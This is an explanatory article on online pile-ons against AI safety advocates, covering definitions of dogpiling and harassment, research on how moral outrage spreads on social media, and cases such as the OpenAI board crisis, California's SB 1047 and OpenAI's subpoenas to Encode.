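# Online pile-ons against AI safety advocates and how to respond to hostile criticism

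## What counts as a pile-on, and who is in the dispute over AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. AI safety advocates are researchers, campaigners and organisations that warn of such harm and try to reduce it, and many of them think AI could lead to human extinction. Their warnings reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and by the autumn of 2026 had become the subject of a dispute in American national politics. Much of that dispute takes place on social media, where thousands of people at once have repeatedly criticised advocates, and where advocates have done the same to others.

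A pile-on is many people criticising one person or group online within a short time, whether or not anyone organised it.

### Pile-ons, harassment and campaigns

Pile-ons are older than social media. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, defines *dogpile* as many people posting unfriendly replies in short order to a single posting on Usenet, a discussion network older than the web. In its example, a missionary posts a simplistic appeal to a forum for atheists, who dogpile the missionary without planning it or needing to lie.

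Some other definitions are narrower. The Law Commission's *Abusive and offensive online communications*, a review of the criminal law in England and Wales, uses "pile on" harassment to mean coordinated harassment of an individual. The Commons Library's *Surviving the Pile-On*, a guide for campaigners, lists a "mistruth" as one of the main components. A movement that adopts either definition assumes, before reading the replies, that its critics are organised or wrong.

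Suppose a researcher called Dana posts a chart of accidents involving AI systems that counts some of them twice. If four colleagues point this out over a week, that is ordinary criticism. It is a pile-on if an account with half a million followers reposts the chart with the words "they make it up" and 3,000 people reply by evening, even if most of them only repeat the correct point that she double-counted. An account like that, whose post brings its audience to a target, is an amplifier.

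Now suppose some of those followers write to Dana's private address to call her vermin, and ring her employer at night. This is networked harassment, in which many people connected through social media abuse one target. If a consultancy pays thirty commentators to attack the chart on the same morning, in wording it supplies, while each appears to speak independently, the attack is a coordinated campaign. A campaign may also use sockpuppets, which are accounts that someone runs under a false identity to hide who is speaking.

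One event can be all of these, or it can be only a pile-on, which can still hurt. *The View from the Other Side* (2017), a study of users of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum whose rules forbid calls for dogpiling, notes that the messages often travel through private channels, so a sender may not realise that the target is getting hundreds of similar ones. Even if each message is fairly mild, the target may still feel threatened. The *Online harassment* guidance from Singapore's Ministry of Law warns that many minor posts about one person at around the same time may add up to harassment.

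Harassment can also start from true claims. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of researchers who had been harassed online, found that the claims that led a hostile community to target someone were generally true, though the community framed them to defame. One example is a white supremacist group telling its members, accurately, that a researcher is Black. Other people often don't see the hate mail and phone calls that follow.

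Whether a pile-on is organised is the hardest thing to tell from outside. The glossary *Doxing, Sealioning, and Rage Farming* distinguishes dogpiling, which may be spontaneous, from "brigading", which is typically planned. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Social Media Futures* points out that brigades usually consist of real people posting under real names. They therefore look much like the crowd that gathers when somebody prominent says something wrong.

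### Three things in one post

Here is an invented reply to Dana: "Doomer grifter. Her salary comes from a fund that lobbies for these rules, and she counted eleven accidents twice."

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction. "Doomer grifter" is a personal attack, meaning criticism of who someone is, or of their character or associations, instead of what they claim. The remark about her salary is a conflict-of-interest charge, the claim that someone's money, job or ties make their statements unreliable. The remark about the eleven accidents is substantive criticism, meaning criticism of a claim, its evidence or a person's documented conduct that others can check and answer. The double-counting it points out would still be there without the insult. "She deleted the correction" is also substantive criticism, even though it is about Dana, because anyone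 with an archived copy can test it.

People often dismiss the conflict-of-interest charge as an ad hominem fallacy, but they are only sometimes right. If Dana publishes her list of accidents and adds it up, readers can check the total themselves, whoever employs her. But if she writes, "I have seen unpublished test results, and they are alarming," readers have only her word, and her salary is a fair reason to want confirmation from someone else.

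The weight of testimony depends on how much more likely a person is to say something if it is true than if it is false. Suppose Dana would raise the alarm 90% of the time when the results are bad and 10% of the time when they are fine. Her alarm then multiplies the odds that the results are bad by nine, and a reader who began at 50% should move to 90%. If her funder's wishes would lead her to raise the alarm 60% of the time even when the results are fine, the multiplier drops to 1.5 and the reader should move only to 60%. Her alarm is then much weaker evidence that the results are bad, but it is not evidence that they are fine.

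In most public arguments, readers can check the reasoning but have to take some of the premises on trust, along with the choice of what to include. Every item on a list can be accurate even if the list omits cases that don't fit. A conflict of interest is a good reason to look for omitted cases, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

*A guide to the AI tribes* opens by disclosing that its author, Justen, works at a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety and one of the guide's subjects. Readers can check the guide's dates and grant totals against other records, but its judgements about which groups matter and how to characterise them call for more care.

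### The parties

**AI safety advocates** became famous through open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The Center for AI Safety followed with a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are building the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for over two decades, thought a pause was too weak and wanted development shut down. According to Justen, most advocates share the complaint that private companies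 are gathering enormous power without answering for the harm they impose on everyone else. Advocates disagree fiercely about Anthropic, which some regard as the cautious company that may prevent a catastrophe and others regard as hypocritical.

**Effective altruists and rationalists** supplied much of the early money and many of the early ideas for AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Concern for future generations later led many effective altruists to focus on AI, since extinction would prevent every future life. For the same reason, they object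 to people who weigh only present costs and benefits. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and, by Justen's count, has put more than $530 million into AI risk. The rationalists are an overlapping community that formed around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong and tries to think clearly and avoid cognitive bias.

Neither group is the same thing as AI safety. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development still gets much more of the movement's money than AI does. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, so nobody has the authority to publicly reject an act or person on its behalf. Insiders also blur the boundary between effective altruism and AI safety. *The soul of EA is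 in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a great many former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

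**Accelerationists and investors** want companies to develop AI faster, with little or no regulation. The name comes from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Justen summarizes their argument that regulation could give governments Orwellian powers, that incumbents such as Anthropic could use safety rules to shut out start-ups and open-source developers, and that every delay means lives and discoveries lost. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies, wrote the best-known manifesto. Fewer people use the e/acc label than in 2024, but its ideas have reached the Trump administration, where the venture capitalist and presidential adviser David Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States against China.

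Some of these critics object to effective altruism's money and others to its morals. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, argues that the movement's money runs through both the institutions that build AI and those that hope to govern it, and that the aim is to restrict ordinary people's access. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* attacks the principle that a stranger far away has the same moral claim on you as your own daughter, which is a substantive and very old disagreement about ethics. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, responds by pointing to its results. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits its donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives.

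Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them. It is hard to see how the same ties could make people both too eager to regulate the industry and too compromised to do so, though each description might well fit different people in a loose movement. No one can test a charge this general until critics name the people and decisions they have in mind.

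**Industry-funded political groups** campaign both for and against AI regulation, mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is a significant backer. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that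 none of it went to elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle.

**AI ethics scholars** study harms that AI already does, such as racial bias in facial recognition and in the tools that courts use for sentencing. Timnit Gebru, who researched bias at Google until her disputed departure in 2020, is a leading figure. According to Bristow and colleagues, this group criticizes safety advocates for putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, coming from a narrow and privileged set of people, and drawing money and attention away from those whom AI is hurting now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions on superintelligence weaken the governance of AI. Safety advocates reply that the ethicists dismiss catastrophic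 risk without sound arguments and use words like "pseudo-religious". The ethicists have also had their own concerns dismissed as "pet issues". Bristow and colleagues warn that the picture of two camps is itself a stereotype, since people in both support many of the same policies.

The most pointed label in this dispute is TESCREAL, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined. It stands for transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human biology), extropianism (an optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will abruptly transform history), rationalism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through space), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority). Critics who use the label say that these movements overlap and have roots in eugenics, and that these origins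 discredit the work on extinction risk.

Part of this intellectual ancestry is easy to document. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all belonged to the Extropians mailing list. But many on that list wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, which is closer to what accelerationists want today than to what Yudkowsky wants. Defenders say that the label lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates have believed. The second reply seems right. Like a conflict of interest, someone's intellectual ancestry can justify a hard look at their values, but it can't settle whether people will be able to control a powerful AI.

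### Why so much of this happens on X

The people who build AI use X, formerly Twitter, although those who follow AI closely are a tiny share of its users. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) gives X 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, against 141.5 million for its rival Threads. Researchers announce papers and resignations on X, and when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit over safety in September 2026, the thread passed 100 million views. *How Elon Musk’s X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026) adds that chief executives feud there, policy discussions unfold there and start-ups make deals in private messages. When a safety advocate faces a pile-on on X, colleagues, possible employers and some of the officials they hope to persuade can see it.

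Hard numbers on who takes part are older. *German and English Sociotechnical Imaginaries in the AI Debate* (2023), a report of a conference talk by the media researcher Vanessa Richter, says that AI experts appeared to drive much of the discussion on Twitter. The study she and her colleagues later published, announced in ZeMKI's *New publication about stakeholders in the US and German AI discourse* (2026), covers 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT came out and Elon Musk bought the platform. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) provides a more recent count from a smaller rival to X. It mapped a community of 1,826 accounts around AI research, 588 accounts of anti-AI activists and 349 of pro-AI activists. Those groups are small by the standards of a pile-on, though X may well differ.

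*Memes > Doom*, an analysis of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, found that the largest category of negative content was about AI's effect on art and creative work. Extinction, data centres and job losses were less prominent. But in a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so most of the country may side with an advocate who gets a thousand jeering replies on X.

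## How a pile-on forms and grows

One person's accusation can lead to a thousand jeering replies. The communication scholar Alice Marwick describes how this happens in a model she calls morally motivated networked harassment. She based it on interviews with 28 targets of online harassment and nine people who worked on trust and safety at social media platforms.

### From accusation to punishment

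First, someone accuses the target of breaking a moral rule that a community cares about. Marwick thinks dislike alone isn't enough to start a pile-on, so when the original offence is slight, critics often reframe it as something worse. One of her interviewees, a writer who campaigns against prejudice towards fat people, had asked her readers to fund her work. Members of a hostile Reddit forum tried to calculate how many hours she worked and how much of the money she spent on coffee, and came to believe she was making money illegitimately. Critics can turn "Dana's chart has an error" into "Dana gets paid to frighten people" in much the same way.

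Next, an amplifier passes the accusation on to a large following. The amplifier often sends no abuse and may not ask anyone else to, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The followers share a moral outlook, so many of them feel justified in punishing the target. By joining in, they also show each other which side they are on. The target often goes quiet afterwards, and the community becomes more certain of the moral rule it was enforcing.

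The same post can go through these steps twice, first against the person it criticises and then against its author. A musician whom Marwick calls Elise criticised a white-owned Chinese restaurant that advertised its food as a "clean" alternative. Large progressive accounts reposted her, and she began to worry that their followers would go after the owner. Then accounts hostile to "social justice warriors" found the thread, and Elise received hundreds of attacks over several days, most of which called *her* the racist.

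Platforms are bad at catching pile-ons because their rules are mostly written to catch one person who sends fifty nasty messages. In a pile-on, one person posts a single criticism and fifty followers send one message each.

The model is weakest on the crowd's motives. Marwick tried to recruit people who had harassed others, but nobody came forward, so she relied on targets and platform staff. Her account does fit the theory in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), an earlier study of "online firestorms". The study draws on research into altruistic punishment, in which people punish wrongdoers even though it leaves them somewhat worse off and brings no material gain. People who join a pile-on may sincerely believe they are doing a public service.

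Other participants may just be hostile people. A survey across many countries, *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. But *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) found that divisive offline events also drew in Twitter users who were not already disposed to hostility. In 2020, an American election year, such events drove every major shift in hostility on Twitter, and the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified them. A big pile-on probably contains both kinds of people, and the target can't easily tell them apart.

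### What the amplifier wants

*I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job*, an interview study of harassed researchers, accepts Marwick's sequence and also distinguishes pile-ons by whether the charge is true, the amplifier's outrage is sincere, and the attack is coordinated. Its 17 interviews suggest four combinations of these factors.

| Amplifier's motive | The charge | The outrage | The attack |
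|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of a close-knit hostile community | Generally true, with a defamatory framing | Sincere | Coordinated through the community's own forum, often by private mail and phone |
| Political belief, with an appeal to a wide public | Sometimes true, but usually vague, misleading or false | Sincere | Uncoordinated and public |
| Self-protection by someone whom the target is investigating | False or badly out of context | Manufactured | Uncoordinated and public |
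| Money, votes or listeners | True or false | Insincere | Uncoordinated and public |

"Coordinated" has a loose meaning here. A forum post that encourages members to write to a researcher counts as coordination, even if nobody pays them or supplies the wording.

Nine of the 17 interviewees described the second combination. All nine had faced right-leaning amplifiers, and two had also faced left-leaning ones. Six described the fourth, including one whose amplifier sold dietary supplements. The third was a leading worry for interviewees whose research others were trying to stop. One anthropologist feared that the group under study would get other people to attack by portraying the anthropologist as a sympathiser.

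These counts can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals. The motives are also the targets' guesses, though often informed ones, since harassers tend to announce their reasons. The study takes a more cynical view of the crowd's motives than Marwick does. It interprets people who join a public pile-on as performing for the amplifier and each other, whatever the amplifier wants. Neither study included interviews with the crowd, so the disagreement is unresolved.

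Still, people under attack tend to confuse the three distinctions, so it is useful to keep them separate. Suppose the account that reposts Dana's chart belongs to a man who sells supplements and doesn't care about AI. His outrage is fake, but Dana still counted eleven accidents twice, and many of the 3,000 people who reply may be sincerely annoyed about it. If her colleagues prove that he is a cynic, they still haven't answered his criticism or the people who replied.

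### Do moral words make a post spread?

The best-known evidence on why accusations spread comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words in each that appeared in a dictionary of moral words, a dictionary of emotional words, or both. Words in both, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker and less consistent effects.

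If each moral-emotional word raises a tweet's expected retweets by 20%, three such words raise them by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. A tweet expected to get 100 retweets without those words would be expected to get about 173 with them.

Whether outrage spreads depends on the topic and the audience. On same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, at a time when most posts on the subject were celebratory. Sadness was associated with less sharing on all three topics. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also helped a tweet spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among opponents. A furious post about Dana would therefore probably spread most among people who already distrust AI safety advocates.

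*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) describes a common explanation for the pattern. People share moral and emotional posts to strengthen their group identity, these posts attract attention, and likes and recommendation algorithms amplify both tendencies.

Some researchers doubted the evidence that moral words make tweets spread. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, made up a deliberately absurd rival theory, "XYZ contagion", according to which tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. According to the paper's results, quoted in a blog post by Bownds (2022), the letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections of messages tested, including tweets about #MeToo and the 2016 US election. People presumably don't retweet messages because of these letters,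 so a similar result for moral words is weaker evidence than it looks, though the effect may still be real.

The newest evidence suggests that moral-emotional words do increase sharing, but by less than first estimated. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a large preregistered replication that found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. Combining the available studies gave a figure of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. A conceptual replication that used the language model GPT-3.5 to measure moral-emotional content also found the effect. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original paper, so a replication by sceptics would be more convincing, but registering the analysis plan in advance left them less room to steer the result.

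The effect may also depend on the subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science on Social Media* examined tweets that mentioned research papers about COVID-19. Each positive emotional word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because it counted emotional words in general, but it is a reason not to assume that anger is always what spreads.

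All of these studies of real tweets are correlational. People may use words like "hate" more when they write about news that would have spread widely anyway.

How far an accusation spreads probably depends far more on who reposts it than on how it is worded. Even if the wording causes the whole 12% increase per word, three moral-emotional words multiply expected sharing by only 1.4. If Dana's first critic has 2,000 followers and the account with half a million followers reposts the criticism, the potential audience becomes about 250 times as large.

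### Learning outrage and overestimating it

Likes and shares also affect what people post next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. If a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares one day, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next.

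That effect is small. Someone who posts forty outraged tweets in a day would post about one more the next day. The researchers note that small effects can accumulate, and they found a larger effect among people newer to Twitter, who may have had more left to learn. Users whose networks were politically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own politics. These findings can't explain why 3,000 people turned on Dana one Tuesday, but they may help explain why so many of them were in the habit of expressing outrage online.

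To test cause and effect, the same team ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through a dozen tweets from their new network, then chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could. In the first experiment, outrage got more likes, and participants chose it increasingly often. Those who had first seen a mostly outraged feed tended to choose outrage from the first turn. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. The incentive may have made participants adapt more readily than people do when they argue about something they care about. But the second result is encouraging because it suggests that audiences can also teach people to express less outrage.

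Readers tend to overestimate how angry other people are. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023). They messaged people within 15 minutes of a political tweet to ask how outraged they had felt while writing it, then had other people read the tweets and guess. In three rounds, with 110, 190 and 350 readers, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. Readers did not overestimate happiness. The error was somewhat larger among readers who used social media more to follow politics, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

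It isn't clear whether readers see anger that isn't there or correctly read tweets whose authors wrote more angrily than they felt. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because readers' habits predicted the gap and the authors' characteristics that they checked did not. None of the readers was looking at tweets about themselves, and a target who does may well misjudge by more.

People overestimated outrage even more when they judged a whole feed instead of single tweets. The team showed 600 participants one of two feeds whose authors had reported equal outrage. One feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets they had judged fairly accurately. Participants rated the first network's collective outrage at 5.8 out of 7 and the second's at 3.5. The first feed's tweets had averaged 5.3 when people judged them one at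 a time, so participants seem to have given the angriest tweets extra weight. In another experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the first feed thought that outraged posts were more acceptable in that network and that its members disliked the other political party more.

This suggests a loop in which people overestimate the crowd's anger, conclude that anger is normal there, and add their own. The experiments support the first two steps but did not test the third.

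In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage…"*, Carriere (2026) rechecked the data and found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. The results held up after he corrected the error, but he did not test them with new participants.

### When fair comments add up

A post can draw thousands of hostile comments even if hardly any of its readers are hostile. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 123 million views and 14,900 comments, or about 1.2 comments for every 10,000 views. If one comment in five were hostile, a figure assumed only for illustration, Coxon would face about 3,000 hostile comments, roughly one for every 41,000 views, even if nobody organised them. If only one in twenty were hostile, there would still be about 745. Reading 3,000 comments at ten seconds each takes more than eight hours.

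At the same rates, a post with 10,000 views gets one comment, perhaps two, and its author sees a hostile one about every fourth post. An author who is used to that and wakes up to 3,000 will naturally suspect a plot, even though the average reader is no more hostile than before.

The rates will change as a post spreads, because it reaches strangers who know nothing about the author and may dislike the whole subject. Views also include repeat visits, and some people comment more than once. The calculation shows only that volume is poor evidence of an organiser. A given pile-on could still be organised, since a few hundred paid comments would be hard to spot among 3,000 spontaneous ones, so anyone who suspects an organiser would need to look for other signs.

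Many of the comments in a pile-on may not be hostile. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin describe a "paradox of viral outrage", in which each comment may seem fair while the total looks like bullying. "You counted eleven accidents twice, please fix it" is a reasonable thing to write to Dana. But if 3,000 people write it, all but the first few tell her nothing new, and she can truthfully say that a mob descended on her even though each person was polite and correct.

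The size of the crowd may also make its members harsher. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* links the belief that others condemn an act to a stronger urge to punish it. The paper suggests that a few strong condemners could attract people who happen to see their posts, which would make the condemners more visible and attract still more people, until the punishment becomes excessive. It proposes this as a possible explanation of online shaming and leaves it for future experiments to test.

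The idea is plausible partly because a crowd has no way to agree on how severe a punishment should be. Most of Dana's critics might think that double-counting eleven accidents deserves only a correction and slight embarrassment. Ten comments would be enough for that, but nobody is in a position to tell people to stop after the tenth.

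## Attacks on AI safety advocates from 2023 to mid-2026

### Helen Toner and the OpenAI board

In November 2023 a leaderless crowd turned on Helen Toner, a 31-year-old Australian researcher at Georgetown University and one of OpenAI's six directors. The board's duty was to OpenAI's nonprofit mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not to investors. On Friday 17 November it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive and Toner was leaving the board.

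Because the board said so little, other people guessed at its motive, and many pointed to effective altruism. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), three of the six directors had deep ties to the movement, including Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors was an effective altruist.

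Vinod Khosla, the first venture investor in OpenAI, wrote that the board's "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. He also scoffed at "fancy titles", citing Toner's as an example. Less than a week before the board fired Sam Altman, Khosla had dismissed worries about the company's unusual structure with "who freaking cares?" *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared the crisis to the collapse a year earlier of a start-up run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist and convicted fraudster. The comparison was odd, because at OpenAI the people with ties to effective altruism were the ones who fired Altman.

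Toner replied on X that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. In December she told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had stopped trusting Altman. She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately, and she called the warning an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

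A second round followed in May 2024, when Toner gave a long interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying to the board, which she said had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. An anonymous X user objected, in a post with about 200,000 views, that the model behind ChatGPT had already been available to programmers. Gary Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the chatbot was a different product and that the board should have known it was coming. The dispute was over what a board should be told, not over the facts.

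The same post accused Toner of "outright lying". She had said the directors didn't want the company to fall apart, but had earlier said its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Marcus answers that what the board wanted was different from what it was prepared to accept, which seems right.

The claim that effective altruists fired Altman to slow AI down is very probably false. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. Toner also denied the claim, though her denial would be weak evidence by itself, since she had a reputation to protect. Adam D'Angelo voted to remove Altman but kept his board seat, which is hard to explain if the problem was a cult in the boardroom. In May 2026, two former directors testified to a jury about Altman's honesty (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable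 breach claims*).

Whether Altman misled the board remains disputed. The testimony shows what the directors say they believed, and OpenAI said in its summary of the WilmerHale review that his conduct had not required his removal.

The criticism of how the board behaved was fair and didn't depend on a theory about anyone's religion. In *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Platformer defended the idea of a nonprofit board but wrote that this one had "botched its role badly". According to an early report, the directors hadn't thought they needed advice from lawyers or communications professionals. Even Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to effective altruist causes, told Semafor that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary schemes of this kind.

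### SB 1047 and the threat of jail

The next fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have made developers write and follow plans for preventing catastrophes. In its final form it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security Project Action and the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

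In June 2024 the start-up incubator Y Combinator published an open letter, which many start-ups signed, warning that AI developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Investors and founders repeated versions of this warning on social media.

The claim was false, but it was based on a real clause in the bill, which at that time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something you know to be untrue. A founder who honestly certified her safety plan would not have committed perjury if a terrorist later misused her model in a way she hadn't foreseen. But if she certified safety tests that she knew nobody had run, she might have committed perjury and could in principle have gone to prison.

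Wiener replied in his own open letter that the jail claim was untrue. In August he amended the bill to remove the perjury clause, leaving only civil penalties. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, later listed the jail claim among misrepresentations of the bill.

Critics also attacked the bill's sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and might have gained customers from the bill. The conflict-of-interest charge was reasonable. Hendrycks gave up his stake and invited the bill's venture-capital opponents, who had invested in companies the bill might have regulated, to do the same.

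Some critics made a cruder version of the charge, calling the whole bill an effective altruist plot. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account, jokes that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy". The group was an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted a state computing cluster for academics, and somebody merged its proposal with the safety provisions. Elon Musk's endorsement made it harder for opponents to present the bill as the work of nanny-state Democrats.

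The serious dispute was about open-source AI. Anyone can modify a model once its developer has released it for download, so opponents asked how the developer could take responsibility for what strangers did with it. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that a company able to spend $100 million on a model could afford to test it. Both arguments have some force, because a duty of reasonable care is familiar from other industries, but nobody knew what courts would require of a company that could never recall its product.

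Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses, and he didn't mention jail. The false claim may have added to the opposition he was responding to, but no one can say how much.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode's next California bill, SB 53, passed, and Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. It requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 10 October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI one evening in August, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Legislators were still debating the bill at the time, and the subpoena demanded his private communications about it, among other things. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked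 on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode had three full-time employees and that one of its officers described being pursued by a half-trillion-dollar company as terrifying.

Calvin told Goldman he had waited until the bill was law because he wanted people to discuss its merits, not a feud between Encode and OpenAI. He accused the company of using a lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In the same thread, he said he used OpenAI's products and that some of its safety research deserved praise.

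Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin that this raised questions about who was funding Encode, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing the group. He said that subpoenas were a routine way to find out, and that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

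OpenAI had good reason to be wary of Musk. On a page about the dispute, it accuses him of years of baseless lawsuits and public attacks. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that in 2026 a judge accepted a jury's verdict against him and dismissed his claims. It was therefore fair to ask whether he paid for Encode's work. Calvin answered that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode's siding with Musk on a point of law was poor evidence that he did fund it. Nobody suspected Delaware's attorney general of taking his money, and *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* notes that the court had also accepted a brief from her.

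Kwon then published the list of documents OpenAI had demanded, so that people could judge for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post openly hostile to the company. Several concern Musk. The seventh covers all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, "including" any that involve Musk.

Kwon said that "all" was standard language, which the two sides' lawyers would normally negotiate down. But the eighth request, about an open letter to OpenAI, covers only documents concerning Musk's involvement. The SB 53 request has no such limit, although whoever drafted the list knew how to write one.

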